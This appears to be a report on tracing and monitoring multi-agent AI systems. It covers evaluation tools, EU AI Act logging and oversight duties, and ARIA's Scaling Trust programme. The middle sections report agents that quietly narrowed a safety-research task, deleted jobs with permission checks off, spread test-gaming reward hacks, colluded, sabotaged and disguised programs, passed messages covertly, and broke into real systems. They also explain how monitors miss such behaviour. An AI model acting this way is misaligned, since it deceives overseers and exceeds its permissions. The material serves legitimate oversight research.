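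The scores appear beside the traces, so an engineer can sort by score and open the worst run. The package can also pair the samples in two evaluations and test whether the difference between the evaluations is larger than chance would explain. If the shop rewrote the records agent's instructions, it could compare the refund tests from before and after. The package also has an import for Scout.

Sinha, who built the package, demonstrates it on simple sums such as 2 + 2. The demonstration doesn't show whether the tree stays readable when several agents work at once.

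### Docent: exploring before defining

The shop can write a scanner only once it knows what to look for. Docent, a platform from the research organisation Transluce, also helps with open questions such as "why do refunds fail?" The user puts the question to a coding agent, which writes a short program called Analysis Plan. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes its two kinds of step:

- A query step selects or counts runs, using a restricted form of the database language SQL.
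- A reading step asks a language model a question about each row that a query returns.

The shop might use a query to select the failed refund tests, then one reading step to describe the mistake in each test and another to group the descriptions. If one group were "price wrong by a factor of ten", the shop could define that mistake precisely and search for it in all its runs. The user can require approval before each reading step and can open the transcripts behind a result.

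Transluce warns against asking a model to confirm a suspicion. A model asked to compare two runs will probably find a difference, even a meaningless one. It's safer to have the model measure something in each run separately and then compare the numbers.

Scout can run similar exploratory searches, and Docent can store human labels, so the tools overlap a good deal. Scout has more settings for testing a scanner and for choosing which agents it reads. With Scout, the shop can keep its transcripts on its own computers, although the scanning model's provider still receives the text. Transluce says Docent users sign up on its website and send their runs there.

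### What gets lost in conversion

According to Meridian Labs' *Database Schema*, Scout's format for stored transcripts requires only an identifier. Every other field is optional, so a conversion can succeed and still lose information the reader needs. The table shows how the refund trace converts to Scout's format.

| In the original trace | Where Scout can store it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
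| Parent links | In optional events that mark the start of each span | A converter copies only the messages, which turns the tree into one list |
| The time of each step | In the same events | Only the run's total time remains |
| A failed check on the records agent's answer | In a custom field; the standard score covers the whole task | The converter drops it, or it looks like a score for the whole run |
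| The names of three agents | In the names of the spans; the standard field holds one agent | The whole run carries the coordinator's name |

The example converter in Meridian Labs' *Importing Transcripts* copies the messages and some general details but no events. That is enough for one agent, but without events Scout could not scan each agent in the refund team separately.

Docent's import from Inspect has similar gaps. Transluce's *Inspect* lists messages, scores, targets and sample details among the imported data, but not step times or links between spans. Docent can represent some of this structure because it lets users arrange transcripts in nested groups, but someone who uploads a team's runs may have to create those groups.

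The tools also differ in what counts as one run. Scout turns each Phoenix trace into one transcript. If the payments agent dropped the trace identifier, Scout would put its payment in a separate transcript, and the scanner could not compare it with the order lookup. For Claude Code, Scout starts a new transcript whenever the user clears the conversation, but joins the separate files that Claude Code creates when it makes a plan and then carries it out. A statement such as "2% of runs contain a mistake" can therefore mean different things for traces from different tools.

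OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out prompts and tool results. Converting the traces can't restore this content, and a scanner would have nothing to read without it.

A schema that trace platforms and evaluation tools could share would need at least:

- an identifier for the run that stays the same in every tool, and a rule for where a run begins and ends
- the parent, start time and end time of each step
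- the identity and version of the agent that took each step
- scores that specify which step or run they apply to, and which scorer or scanner version produced them
- a marker for text that somebody removed, shortened or never recorded

OpenTelemetry's conventions already cover much of this list, including evaluation scores, but many of the fields are optional. Until the tools share more of a standard, the shop can test a conversion using a run with a known mistake. It can run the same scanner on the original platform's export of the £480 refund and on the converted copy. If the scanner flags only the original, the conversion has probably lost something the scanner needs.

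## Teams of hundreds of agents: what monitoring caught and missed

A person can read everything the three refund agents wrote in a few minutes. In November 2026, Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents that worked for more than a day. Nobody can read all the text a team that size produces, so the people in charge have to rely on automatic checks, scores and summaries. In at least one smaller team, these tools missed a problem that an agent had written down in plain words.

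### A thousand agents and one database

The team's task was to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of agents had already done this in 11 days under a researcher's direction, writing 13 million lines of Lean (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger team did it in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering it. That team started with some help, including a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier run.

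One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. Each had its own sandbox, a closed-off virtual machine without internet access. Anthropic had also tried running whole teams on one shared machine, but it had to stop or restart more than half of the 100-agent runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. With separate sandboxes, the agents needed somewhere to share their work:

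- A Postgres database held instructions, tasks and notes. Agents used it to claim tasks and log finished work, which helped them avoid duplicating each other's proofs.
- A Git repository, which keeps earlier versions of files, held the Lean code and the plans. A grader checked the proofs that agents submitted to its main branch.

Together, these records let a supervisor see which agent took on each task and what the result was, but not what the agent tried in between. A database also normally keeps only the latest version of a note, unless its designers store the history. The gateway carried all traffic in and out of the sandboxes, including every request to the model. A copy of that traffic would be a fuller record, with nearly everything the agents read and wrote, but it would not include what a script did inside a sandbox without reporting it.

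Martin and colleagues describe three layers of safety controls. Sandboxes limited what the agents could reach. A classifier screened every command and file edit and could stop dangerous ones, but it had to judge each one before its effects were known. Afterwards, an offline monitor reviewed everything the agents had done and could take into account what happened after each action.

The task was unusually easy to check. Lean verified the proofs, so nobody had to read them for correctness, but people still had to check that the 60 statements meant what was intended. Refunds and research reports have no such checker. Lean also can't show how the agents behaved along the way, such as whether one tried to escape its sandbox.

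### How long it would take to read everything

The earlier Fermat run produced about 6 billion output tokens, and the 1,000-agent run used a third as many, or about 2 billion. The table shows how long one person would need to read different amounts of text, assuming that a token is three-quarters of a word and that a reviewer reads 250 words a minute.

| What the reviewer reads | Words | Reading time |
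|---|---|---|
| Everything the agents wrote | 1.5 billion | 100,000 hours |
| The full output of 10 agents | 15 million | 1,000 hours |
| A 200-word summary of each agent's work every hour | 5.7 million | 380 hours |
| One 200-word summary per agent | 200,000 | 13 hours |

Keeping up with the whole team as it worked would take about 3,500 people reading without a break, or more than three per agent. Reviewers could save a lot of time by skipping the finished Lean code. But the estimate leaves out everything the agents read, such as tool results and each other's notes, which reviewers often need to understand an action.

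Only the last row is realistic for a small staff. It keeps one word in 7,500, so what people can notice depends largely on what the summaries include.

### A concern in a shared notebook

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes an episode in which people were watching the wrong part of the record. A separate commentary, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, retells it in detail. Several Claude agents doing safety research were looking for training data that seems harmless to a monitor but makes a model trained on it misbehave. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to a program that scored them. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and mostly followed the scores, datasets and summaries.

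One agent wrote in its reasoning that the task amounted to getting data past safety monitoring. It acknowledged that this was legitimate research but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It recorded that decision in the notebook, and other agents then did the same. The scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found the reason.

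The explanation was already in a file that people could open, so better tracing would not have helped. The scores evidently didn't measure whether the agents were still looking for new techniques. A count of new techniques tried each day would probably have revealed the change sooner. A scanner that flagged notebook entries in which agents declined or changed part of the task might have done so too. A shared notebook is usually much shorter than the transcripts behind it, so it is a good place for a person to start reading.

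In the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz questions whether Anthropic should want a model to go along with such a request. Mowshowitz would like Claude to be free to refuse openly, but agrees that quietly doing less on safety research could become dangerous. Either way, the researchers should have learned of the decision on the first day, when they could still have explained the task or changed it. They found out only because the agent had written its decision down, which a future agent might not do.

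In another episode from the report, recounted by Mowshowitz, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting other agents on a sensitive computer cluster. Those agents ran unmonitored and with permission checks turned off. Anthropic noticed only after the agent had deleted a large number of other jobs, and it couldn't establish exactly why because logs were missing, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*. Anthropic acknowledged that its offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of such clusters. It plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for problems, a state it calls "eyes on everything."

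Outside reviewers can't find such gaps if they see only the company's account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked solely from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

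### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

We can't be sure that the other agents in the notebook episode changed course because of what they had read. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this kind of influence directly, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

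Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the faulty test. It could also cheat by making the faulty test pass, for example by hard-coding the expected answer. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared file that showed their teammates' code from the previous round, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

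The table combines three of the experiments, all with an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the shared file | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the shared file | 94% |
| In a network of 256, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

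In the first round, the shared file was empty, so agents had no example to copy, but 33% of team agents still cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

Vaid planted one cheater in each network, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On a second problem none cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. The comparison between agents with and without cheating neighbours is weaker evidence than the rest, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. The experiments that changed only the contents of the shared file are more convincing. For instance, adding one accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

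Other models may behave differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so nobody yet knows how often this happens in ordinary work.

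The timing of an intervention also mattered in the study. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. By the time an offline monitor reports the next morning, the cheating may therefore have spread, and a warning may no longer do much.

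### Recording what each agent saw

Vaid could measure the spread because the experiment's software controlled which teammates' work each agent saw. An ordinary trace may not contain that information. Suppose the shop now has hundreds of refund agents and a shared file of completed refunds. One agent skips the order lookup to save time, the payment system accepts its refund, and eighty others later skip the lookup too. If each agent's record is separate, an engineer sees eighty-one similar mistakes and may conclude that the model is prone to skipping the lookup. If the traces also show which agents had read the first agent's entry, the engineer can check whether the mistake spread from there.

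Searching for copied text isn't a reliable substitute. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated after seeing an example wrote its own code. A tool-call span might show that an agent opened the shared file, but the file changes as others add to it. For each shared item an agent reads, the trace would need:

- the item's identifier and version
- the agent that wrote it
- any label it had at that moment, such as "accepted"
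- the time, so that a reader can tell whether the agent read it before or after its own action

The label belongs on the list because agents copied identical code much more often when the system had accepted it. If an audit later changes "accepted" to "rejected" in the shared file, the file no longer shows what the agents saw.

Even a complete record of this kind shows only that one agent could have influenced another. Some agents would have cheated anyway, since a third of agents cheated even with an empty file. To estimate the influence, the engineer has to compare agents that saw the item with similar agents that didn't.

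### Why checks on single agents don't add up

Suppose a customer sends the same complaint about the £48 kettle three times, and three different payments agents each refund £48. Each agent looked up the order and paid the right amount. The automatic check suggested earlier, which compares each refund with the price, would pass all three payments, but the shop has paid £144. Only a check on the total refunded for each order would catch this.

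*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, covers three incidents, including an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group called GTG-1002 misused Claude. Anderson argues that many safety properties don't carry over from single agents to groups of agents. A group may be hard to monitor or correct even if each member isn't, and it may be able to do things that no member could do alone. Anderson also cites research showing that monitors that follow one agent at a time can miss a harmful task divided among several.

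Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples from experiments in which each agent's behaviour might look unremarkable on its own.

- **Identical choices.** In one test, 18 of 30 agents gave their version of the code the same name. In another, agents sharing a job queue all kept asking for their turn, and the system received 2.4 million requests but accepted only 117 jobs. Counting requests across the whole team would reveal this, whereas each agent's log shows only repeated attempts.
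- **Collusion without messages.** Agents playing competing sellers matched each other's prices to the penny after Anthropic removed their private channel. They coordinated through a public list of prices, so a scanner that read only messages would find nothing.
- **Facts that don't reach the group.** Groups of four had to choose between two options when the decisive facts were split among them. Most models chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A record of the final vote doesn't show that one agent knew better.

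In another experiment, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages without telling them about each other. The agents began to sabotage one another's work, and some disguised their programs as another agent's or as routine system software. An investigator who trusted the names in the record could blame the wrong agent, so the system that runs the agents should record which agent started each program.

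Agents can also communicate in places that nobody set up for messages, so a list of approved channels may not cover all their communication. According to Anderson, agents at OpenAI used file names on an internal system as a message board. OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it, and the agents later recreated it. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for the tests involved, so the incident doesn't show whether normal monitoring would have found the board.

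Anderson describes parts of this analysis as speculative because investigations of the OpenAI incident were still under way. Anderson also cites one study that found it easy, at present, to stop harmful ideas from spreading between agents. Checks on single agents remain useful. In Vaid's experiments, a reader could recognise each cheat from one agent's code and needed the team's records only to find out why there were so many cheats.

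### Summaries and AI reviewers

A model can read far more than any team of human reviewers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches the company ran in the summer of 2026 for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests that should have had no internet access.

AI agents carried out the first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because it never reached a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August only because it was collecting transcripts for METR.

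Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. At one minute per transcript, a person would need over 150,000 hours to review them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

That result is reassuring, but it is a weak test of how much the search misses. A search with only a 50% chance of finding each serious incident would still find all four known cases about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble an undiscovered incident. Planting a varied set of fake incidents among the transcripts would give a better estimate.

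Good detection doesn't always stop cheating from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission before the next agent saw it, and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the shared file, nearly always marked "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one then cheated themselves. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the shared file would help. An auditor would still need a copy, so the system should move rejected work to a protected log instead of deleting it.

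The reviewer in that experiment was the same model as the agents it reviewed, and it did well on a task with one clear rule. Anderson nevertheless recommends that monitors be different models, preferably from different companies' model families, because copies of one model may go wrong in the same situation. Anderson also warns against training agents to satisfy an AI reviewer, because they may learn to hide bad behaviour better if it still earns a high reward.

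False alarms also limit how useful monitoring is. If each of the 1,000 Fermat agents took 1,000 actions and a monitor wrongly flagged one action in a thousand, people would have 1,000 false alarms to check. At five minutes each, checking them would take one person 83 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work, though this is far less than reading everything would take.

Summaries produce no list of alarms, so their errors are harder to see. A summary can be accurate and still omit an important fact. In the notebook episode, for example, "The agents improved the existing datasets" would have been true but incomplete. If an agent summarises its own work, the reader also depends on its honesty. Large teams may need several layers of summaries, with helpers reporting to a lead and the lead reporting to a person. If each of three layers kept an important fact 90% of the time, the fact would reach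 the person only about 73% of the time.

People therefore still need to read some of the original record. As with sampled traces, choosing at random mostly finds what is already common. If people read the complete transcripts of ten of the 1,000 agents, chosen at random, they have a 97% chance of finding at least one cheater when 30% of the team cheats, but only a 1% chance when a single agent does. To catch cheating before it spreads, it works better for people to read the shared notes every day and have an AI reviewer search everything else, with each summary and flag linked to the original messages.

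## The EU AI Act: legal duties to keep logs and allow human oversight

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, limits the shop's freedom to decide what its traces contain and how long to keep them if its system is classed as high-risk. Such a system must be able to log events automatically, the organisations behind it must keep those logs for at least six months, and people must be able to oversee it and stop it. The first of these duties start in December 2027. The articles setting out these duties don't mention agents, so it is often unclear how they apply when several companies' agents share a task.

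### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under EU law, such as some medical devices, or its provider can intend it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines mean that a system can't be high-risk in the second way unless its purpose matches one of the listed uses. The list includes deciding who receives public benefits but not refunding a kettle, so the shop has none of the duties below.

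Suppose a city's benefits office runs the same three-agent design, and someone applies for housing support. The records agent looks up the claimant's monthly income (span 3), gets €480, but reports €4,800 (span 4). The coordinator asks a decisions agent to refuse the claim (span 5), and the decisions agent (span 6) uses a tool that sends the refusal letter (span 7).

The records agent could be assessed as part of a high-risk system even if it only looks things up, because connected systems can count as one system under the draft guidelines. Gowling WLG, another law firm, concludes that teams of agents need assessment from end to end. According to Arthur Cox, having an official sign each refusal wouldn't take the system out of the high-risk class, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose.

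The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

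### When the duties start

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. The regulation came into force less than a week before that date.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as benefit decisions | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
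| Systems on the market or in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems meant for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

The date of any guide matters, because even some of the European Commission's answers to common questions give the old timetable.

The third row is hard to apply to agents, because a supplier may replace the language model behind an agent several times a year, and it isn't obvious which replacements would count as a significant change in design. If each model call records the model version, a trace at least shows when the model changed. The question matters less for the benefits office, because its system must comply by August 2030 anyway.

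### Article 12: the system must be able to log

High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logging must make it possible to record events relevant to three purposes:

- finding situations where the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
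- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor how it operates

The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. For other systems, such as a benefits system, logging must provide a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, but the article does not specify what that requires.

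With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the trace would leave out both income figures. The office could argue that the trace still satisfies Article 12, which doesn't mention prompts or tool results, but it would hardly help anyone find a wrongful refusal. It is similarly doubtful whether keeping only a sample of traces would be enough.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that even full records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who had which role, who delegated what and whether anyone exercised oversight. The paper proposes logging each transfer of authority, each oversight checkpoint and the owner of the final decision. It illustrates this with an invented hiring process and the case of *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal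 held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice. These extra fields would be useful to the benefits office, but they are the paper's interpretation of Article 12, which doesn't list them.

### Article 14: people must be able to step in

The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the system must enable those people to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

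- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware that they may rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

A trace helps with the first and third but can't provide the last, especially if spans reach the backend only after each operation ends. The office would need an approval step that shows the official €480 and €4,800 side by side before the letter goes out.

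Knowing about over-reliance may not prevent it. The benefits official might see hundreds of routine refusals a week and fall into the same habit of approval as the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts. An approval record would show that the official clicked "refuse" but not whether they compared the figures.

Halting in a safe state is also harder with several agents. If the office stops its coordinator, a decisions agent on another company's server may keep running and send the letter. The office and its suppliers have to agree in advance what "stopped" means, for example that the claim is on hold, no letter has gone out, and no other agent will pick up the unfinished work.

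### Articles 19 and 26: who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19, as reproduced on the website of the law firm activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Banks and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial law must keep the logs with the records they already keep under that law.

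An office on the free plan of Langfuse or LangSmith would lose its logs well before the six-month minimum. Even six months may be too short for the system's purpose, for example if claimants have a year to appeal.

Article 26 also requires the office to monitor the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell claimants that it uses the system in decisions about them. If the office has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. The office therefore needs a person or a program to check the logs.

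IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, considers a staff chart poor evidence of oversight. Better evidence names the reviewer and shows what they could decide, what prompted them to intervene, where they could escalate a case and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A standard trace contains little of this information.

The table shows which parts of the benefits trace would help with each duty, assuming that the office records content.

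| Duty | Useful records | What they can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Find risky situations (Article 12) | Spans 3 and 4, which show €480 going in and €4,800 coming out | Whether the logging is detailed enough for benefit decisions |
| Find substantial modifications (Article 12) | Model and agent versions in spans 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 | Whether a new model or new instructions count as one |
| Allow human oversight (Article 14) | An extra record of what the official saw and answered before span 7 | Whether the official could judge the case properly |
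| Assign competent people (Article 26) | The reviewer's identity in that extra record | Whether the reviewer had enough training and authority |
| Keep the logs (Articles 19 and 26) | All seven spans | Who controls each one, and how long is long enough |

None of these records can show whether the refusal was lawful, because that depends on the benefit rules, which might count income over a year or ignore part of it.

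### When the agents come from different suppliers

According to the European Commission's FAQ, the rules for AI systems apply to agents, which are not a separate legal category. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. To know who has which duty, the office first has to identify the provider. Broadly, this is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

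If a software company sells the office a finished team of agents, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. If the office buys three agents and connects them itself, it is probably both. The office can also become the provider by using a general office assistant for benefit decisions. The assistant's original supplier must then give the office documentation, technical access and information about known failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the assistant into a high-risk system.

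Suppose the software company rents the decisions agent from a vendor, which runs the agent on its own server. The first six spans are in the office's trace store, and span 7 is in the vendor's. Articles 19 and 26 apply only to logs that providers and deployers control. The vendor may be neither for this system, in which case it could delete span 7 after a week without breaching these articles as written.

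The contract has to fill this gap. Under Article 25, which the European Union revised in 2026, the provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Breaking this duty can now lead to a fine. The rule doesn't apply to suppliers of free, open-source tools and components, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The article doesn't list any terms about traces, so the software company would have to ask for them:

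- The vendor passes on the trace identifier.
- It records the inputs and results of its tool calls.
- It keeps its spans for as long as the office keeps the rest.
- It hands them over in an agreed format when the office or an authority asks.

The Act doesn't specify which organisation must join the separate logs. Article 12 treats traceability as a property of the whole system, so the provider is the natural candidate. But if the vendor's server drops the trace identifier, both companies could keep their logs for six months and still be unable to connect the refusal letter to the €480. An equality body investigating the refusal can obtain documentation in machine-readable form through the market surveillance authority, but the Act doesn't guarantee that the two companies' files can be linked.

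### Data-protection limits

A trace that could reveal an error in the claimant's income includes that income, and may also include details of illness or family. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, as the 2026 amendments restate, and both retention rules make an exception where data-protection law provides otherwise.

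datenschutz notizen, a data-protection blog, describes the six-month minimum as a baseline for retention schedules. It gives the office a legal reason to keep logs for that long, but the office needs its own justification for keeping them longer, such as the time limit for appeals. Nor does the minimum justify copying every document in a claimant's file into the trace.

The amendments also allow organisations to process sensitive data, such as health information, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Organisations must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. This permission doesn't cover ordinary logging, so the office can't use it to justify a general archive of claimants' medical details.

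One compromise is to keep the lookup result and the decision in a restricted store and redact the rest before it leaves the agents' software. Some hash-chain designs let the office erase the text when the retention period ends without breaking the chain. The office should finish any open appeal before erasing it.

### Standards that aren't ready

Providers normally show that they meet EU product rules by following harmonised standards. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The 2026 amendments give the late arrival of these standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

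ISO and IEC have been working on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging. It could give providers details that Article 12 leaves open. But following it would give them a presumption of conformity only if the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard and listed it.

According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission also planned guidelines for 2026 on the high-risk requirements, the duties of providers and deployers, substantial modifications, and responsibilities along the supply chain. The supply-chain guidelines would matter most for agents from several suppliers. Until such guidance exists, a company building a logging system for the Act has to rely on its own reading of the articles.

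### Traccia: labelling spans with articles of the law

Traccia is one product that does this. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Traccia* as a layer on top of OpenTelemetry. Most of them work at the company Algen.AI and apparently developed the product. Traccia collects spans in the usual way and can add a label linking each exported record to an article of the Act. For example, it links logs to Articles 12, 19 and 26, and human reviews to Article 14.

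The paper follows an invented assistant that recommends whether to approve a loan, which is also an Annex III use:

1. The developer registers the assistant and declares it high-risk.
2. One check blocks attempts to manipulate the model, and another finds personal data such as email addresses and removes them.
3. The model makes its recommendation. Traccia records the model's name, the timing and the token counts, along with hashes of the input and output.
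4. A reviewer approves or rejects the result, and Traccia stores the reviewer's identity and comments with the trace.
5. Traccia exports the evidence as a single file with its own hash.

This would save the benefits office a lot of sorting. Traccia also reports model calls that ran without a safety check, which is useful when nobody is sure what each agent does. But a label shows only that a record is relevant to an article, not that it satisfies it. Naik and colleagues leave legal conformity outside the tool's scope and report no test in which a regulator or lawyer judged the evidence.

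Traccia deletes raw traces on a schedule that depends on the customer's billing plan, but it keeps reviews in a separate database. The office might therefore keep an official's approval but lose the trace behind it, unless its plan keeps traces for at least six months. Traccia also limits span nesting to ten levels by default, which a large team of agents might exceed. Most of the system observes and alerts, and the paper leaves policies that block an agent's operations to future work, so the office would need another tool to stop the team.

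### What an outside reviewer still can't judge

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, ask what an independent reviewer needs in order to check agents that trade shares. Their November survey lists ten kinds of record and ranks them by how often the studies they reviewed include them. The most common is the agent's own reasoning and stated confidence, which they consider the weakest evidence. The three least common are human interventions, records from outside the firm's agents, and reruns of a decision on identical inputs. Someone checking compliance with Article 14 would need the records of human interventions.

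No study in the survey records everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Ren and colleagues could read only summaries of some studies, so their counts are provisional. The studies also describe research systems, and a bank's own records may be more complete.

The survey leaves three questions open, and each has a counterpart in the benefits office.

- **Can a reviewer reconstruct one decision without relying on the agent's explanation?** In the office, this means working from the lookup and the letter, not from the agent's statement that the income was too high.
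- **Can a reviewer find every later decision that a bad input affected?** In the survey's invented example, an agent reads a false headline on day 1, stores the belief that a share will do well, and buys on days 3 and 5. If the records agent saved "€4,800" to a shared file, the office would have to find every other decision that used it.
- **Can a supervisor examine many agents at once without trusting any one agent's account?** A city with hundreds of agents would need to compare their records with something they don't control, such as payroll data from the tax authority.

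The Act's six-month rule preserves evidence for these questions only if the system recorded it. The latest US federal guidance on model risk in banking, from April 2026, does not cover agents.

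## ARIA's Scaling Trust: a public programme that funds agent reporting tools

The EU AI Act requires some companies to keep logs, but it doesn't give them tools for turning those logs into something an outsider can check. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, will pay people to build such tools as part of a £49.8 million programme called Scaling Trust. Reporting is a small part of the programme, whose main aim, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), is to let agents deal with one another securely where they can't trust each other.

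So far, all the agents in the refund example have worked for the shop, even when a vendor ran one. ARIA is more interested in cases where the customer sends an agent too. That agent tries to get as much money as it can, the shop's agents try to pay no more than the shop owes, and neither side has much reason to believe the other. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), a set of answers to applicants' questions, uses "adversarial" in the game-theory sense, to describe parties with opposing interests.

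ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme thesis, first published in November 2025 and revised in February 2026, argues that AI is sharply reducing the cost of finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and enforcing them. Nobody would draw up a contract today over 2p worth of pollution, but if AI agents could trust the deal, a delivery van's agent could pay residents' agents a small fee each time the van enters their street.

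The programme has three tracks:

- The Arena will host competitions in which agents deal with each other while other agents attack them.
- Tooling pays for open-source agents and components. The first call, in February 2026, offered £200,000 to £2 million per project and expected to fund four to six teams.
- Fundamental Research pays for theory, such as formal definitions of what it means for an agent to be secure. ARIA planned three research centres at about £2 million to £3 million each, along with smaller projects.

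ARIA expects most of this technology to start at readiness levels 3 to 5 on a nine-point scale, and wants to bring it to level 7. This roughly means moving from laboratory tests to a prototype that works in real conditions.

### Four components

ARIA divides the job of a trustworthy agent into four components, each of which passes its output to the next. In the refund example, they might work like this:

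1. Requirement gathering turns a person's vague wishes into a security policy. The shop's owner might start with "be fair about refunds, but don't let people cheat us". The component would ask questions until it had usable rules, such as never refunding more than the price in the order record.
2. Negotiation combines the two sides' policies into one that both accept. The shop wants a photograph of the cracked kettle, and the customer doesn't want the shop to keep it. Their agents agree that the shop will delete it after 30 days.
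3. The security reasoner turns the shared policy into a protocol, which is an exact sequence of messages and checks, and writes the software for it.
4. Report takes the trace of what the agents then did and produces a "succinct convincing statement" about it.

The thesis describes four levels of skill for the security reasoner, from lowest to highest: only advising a person, combining security tools that people already trust, designing new protocols by itself, and inventing new cryptography. ARIA expects to focus mostly on negotiation and the security reasoner, so Report will probably get a minor share of the tooling money. ARIA also warns that the four-part split of the tooling is only a convenient way of thinking, and that a team may merge the parts.

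### What a report on the refund would have to prove

ARIA says an agent must be able to report the outcome of its dealings to its user "in a way that can be trusted, inspected and verified". ARIA's thesis leaves open whether an agent can prove the chain of its interactions and whether it can explain its reasoning.

The coordinator's message to the customer, "We have refunded £480", is true and succinct, and a busy employee might find it convincing, but it omits the fact that the shop owed only £48. A useful statement has to come with evidence that the reader can check without trusting the agents, and different readers need different evidence.

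| Reader | What the statement has to prove | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
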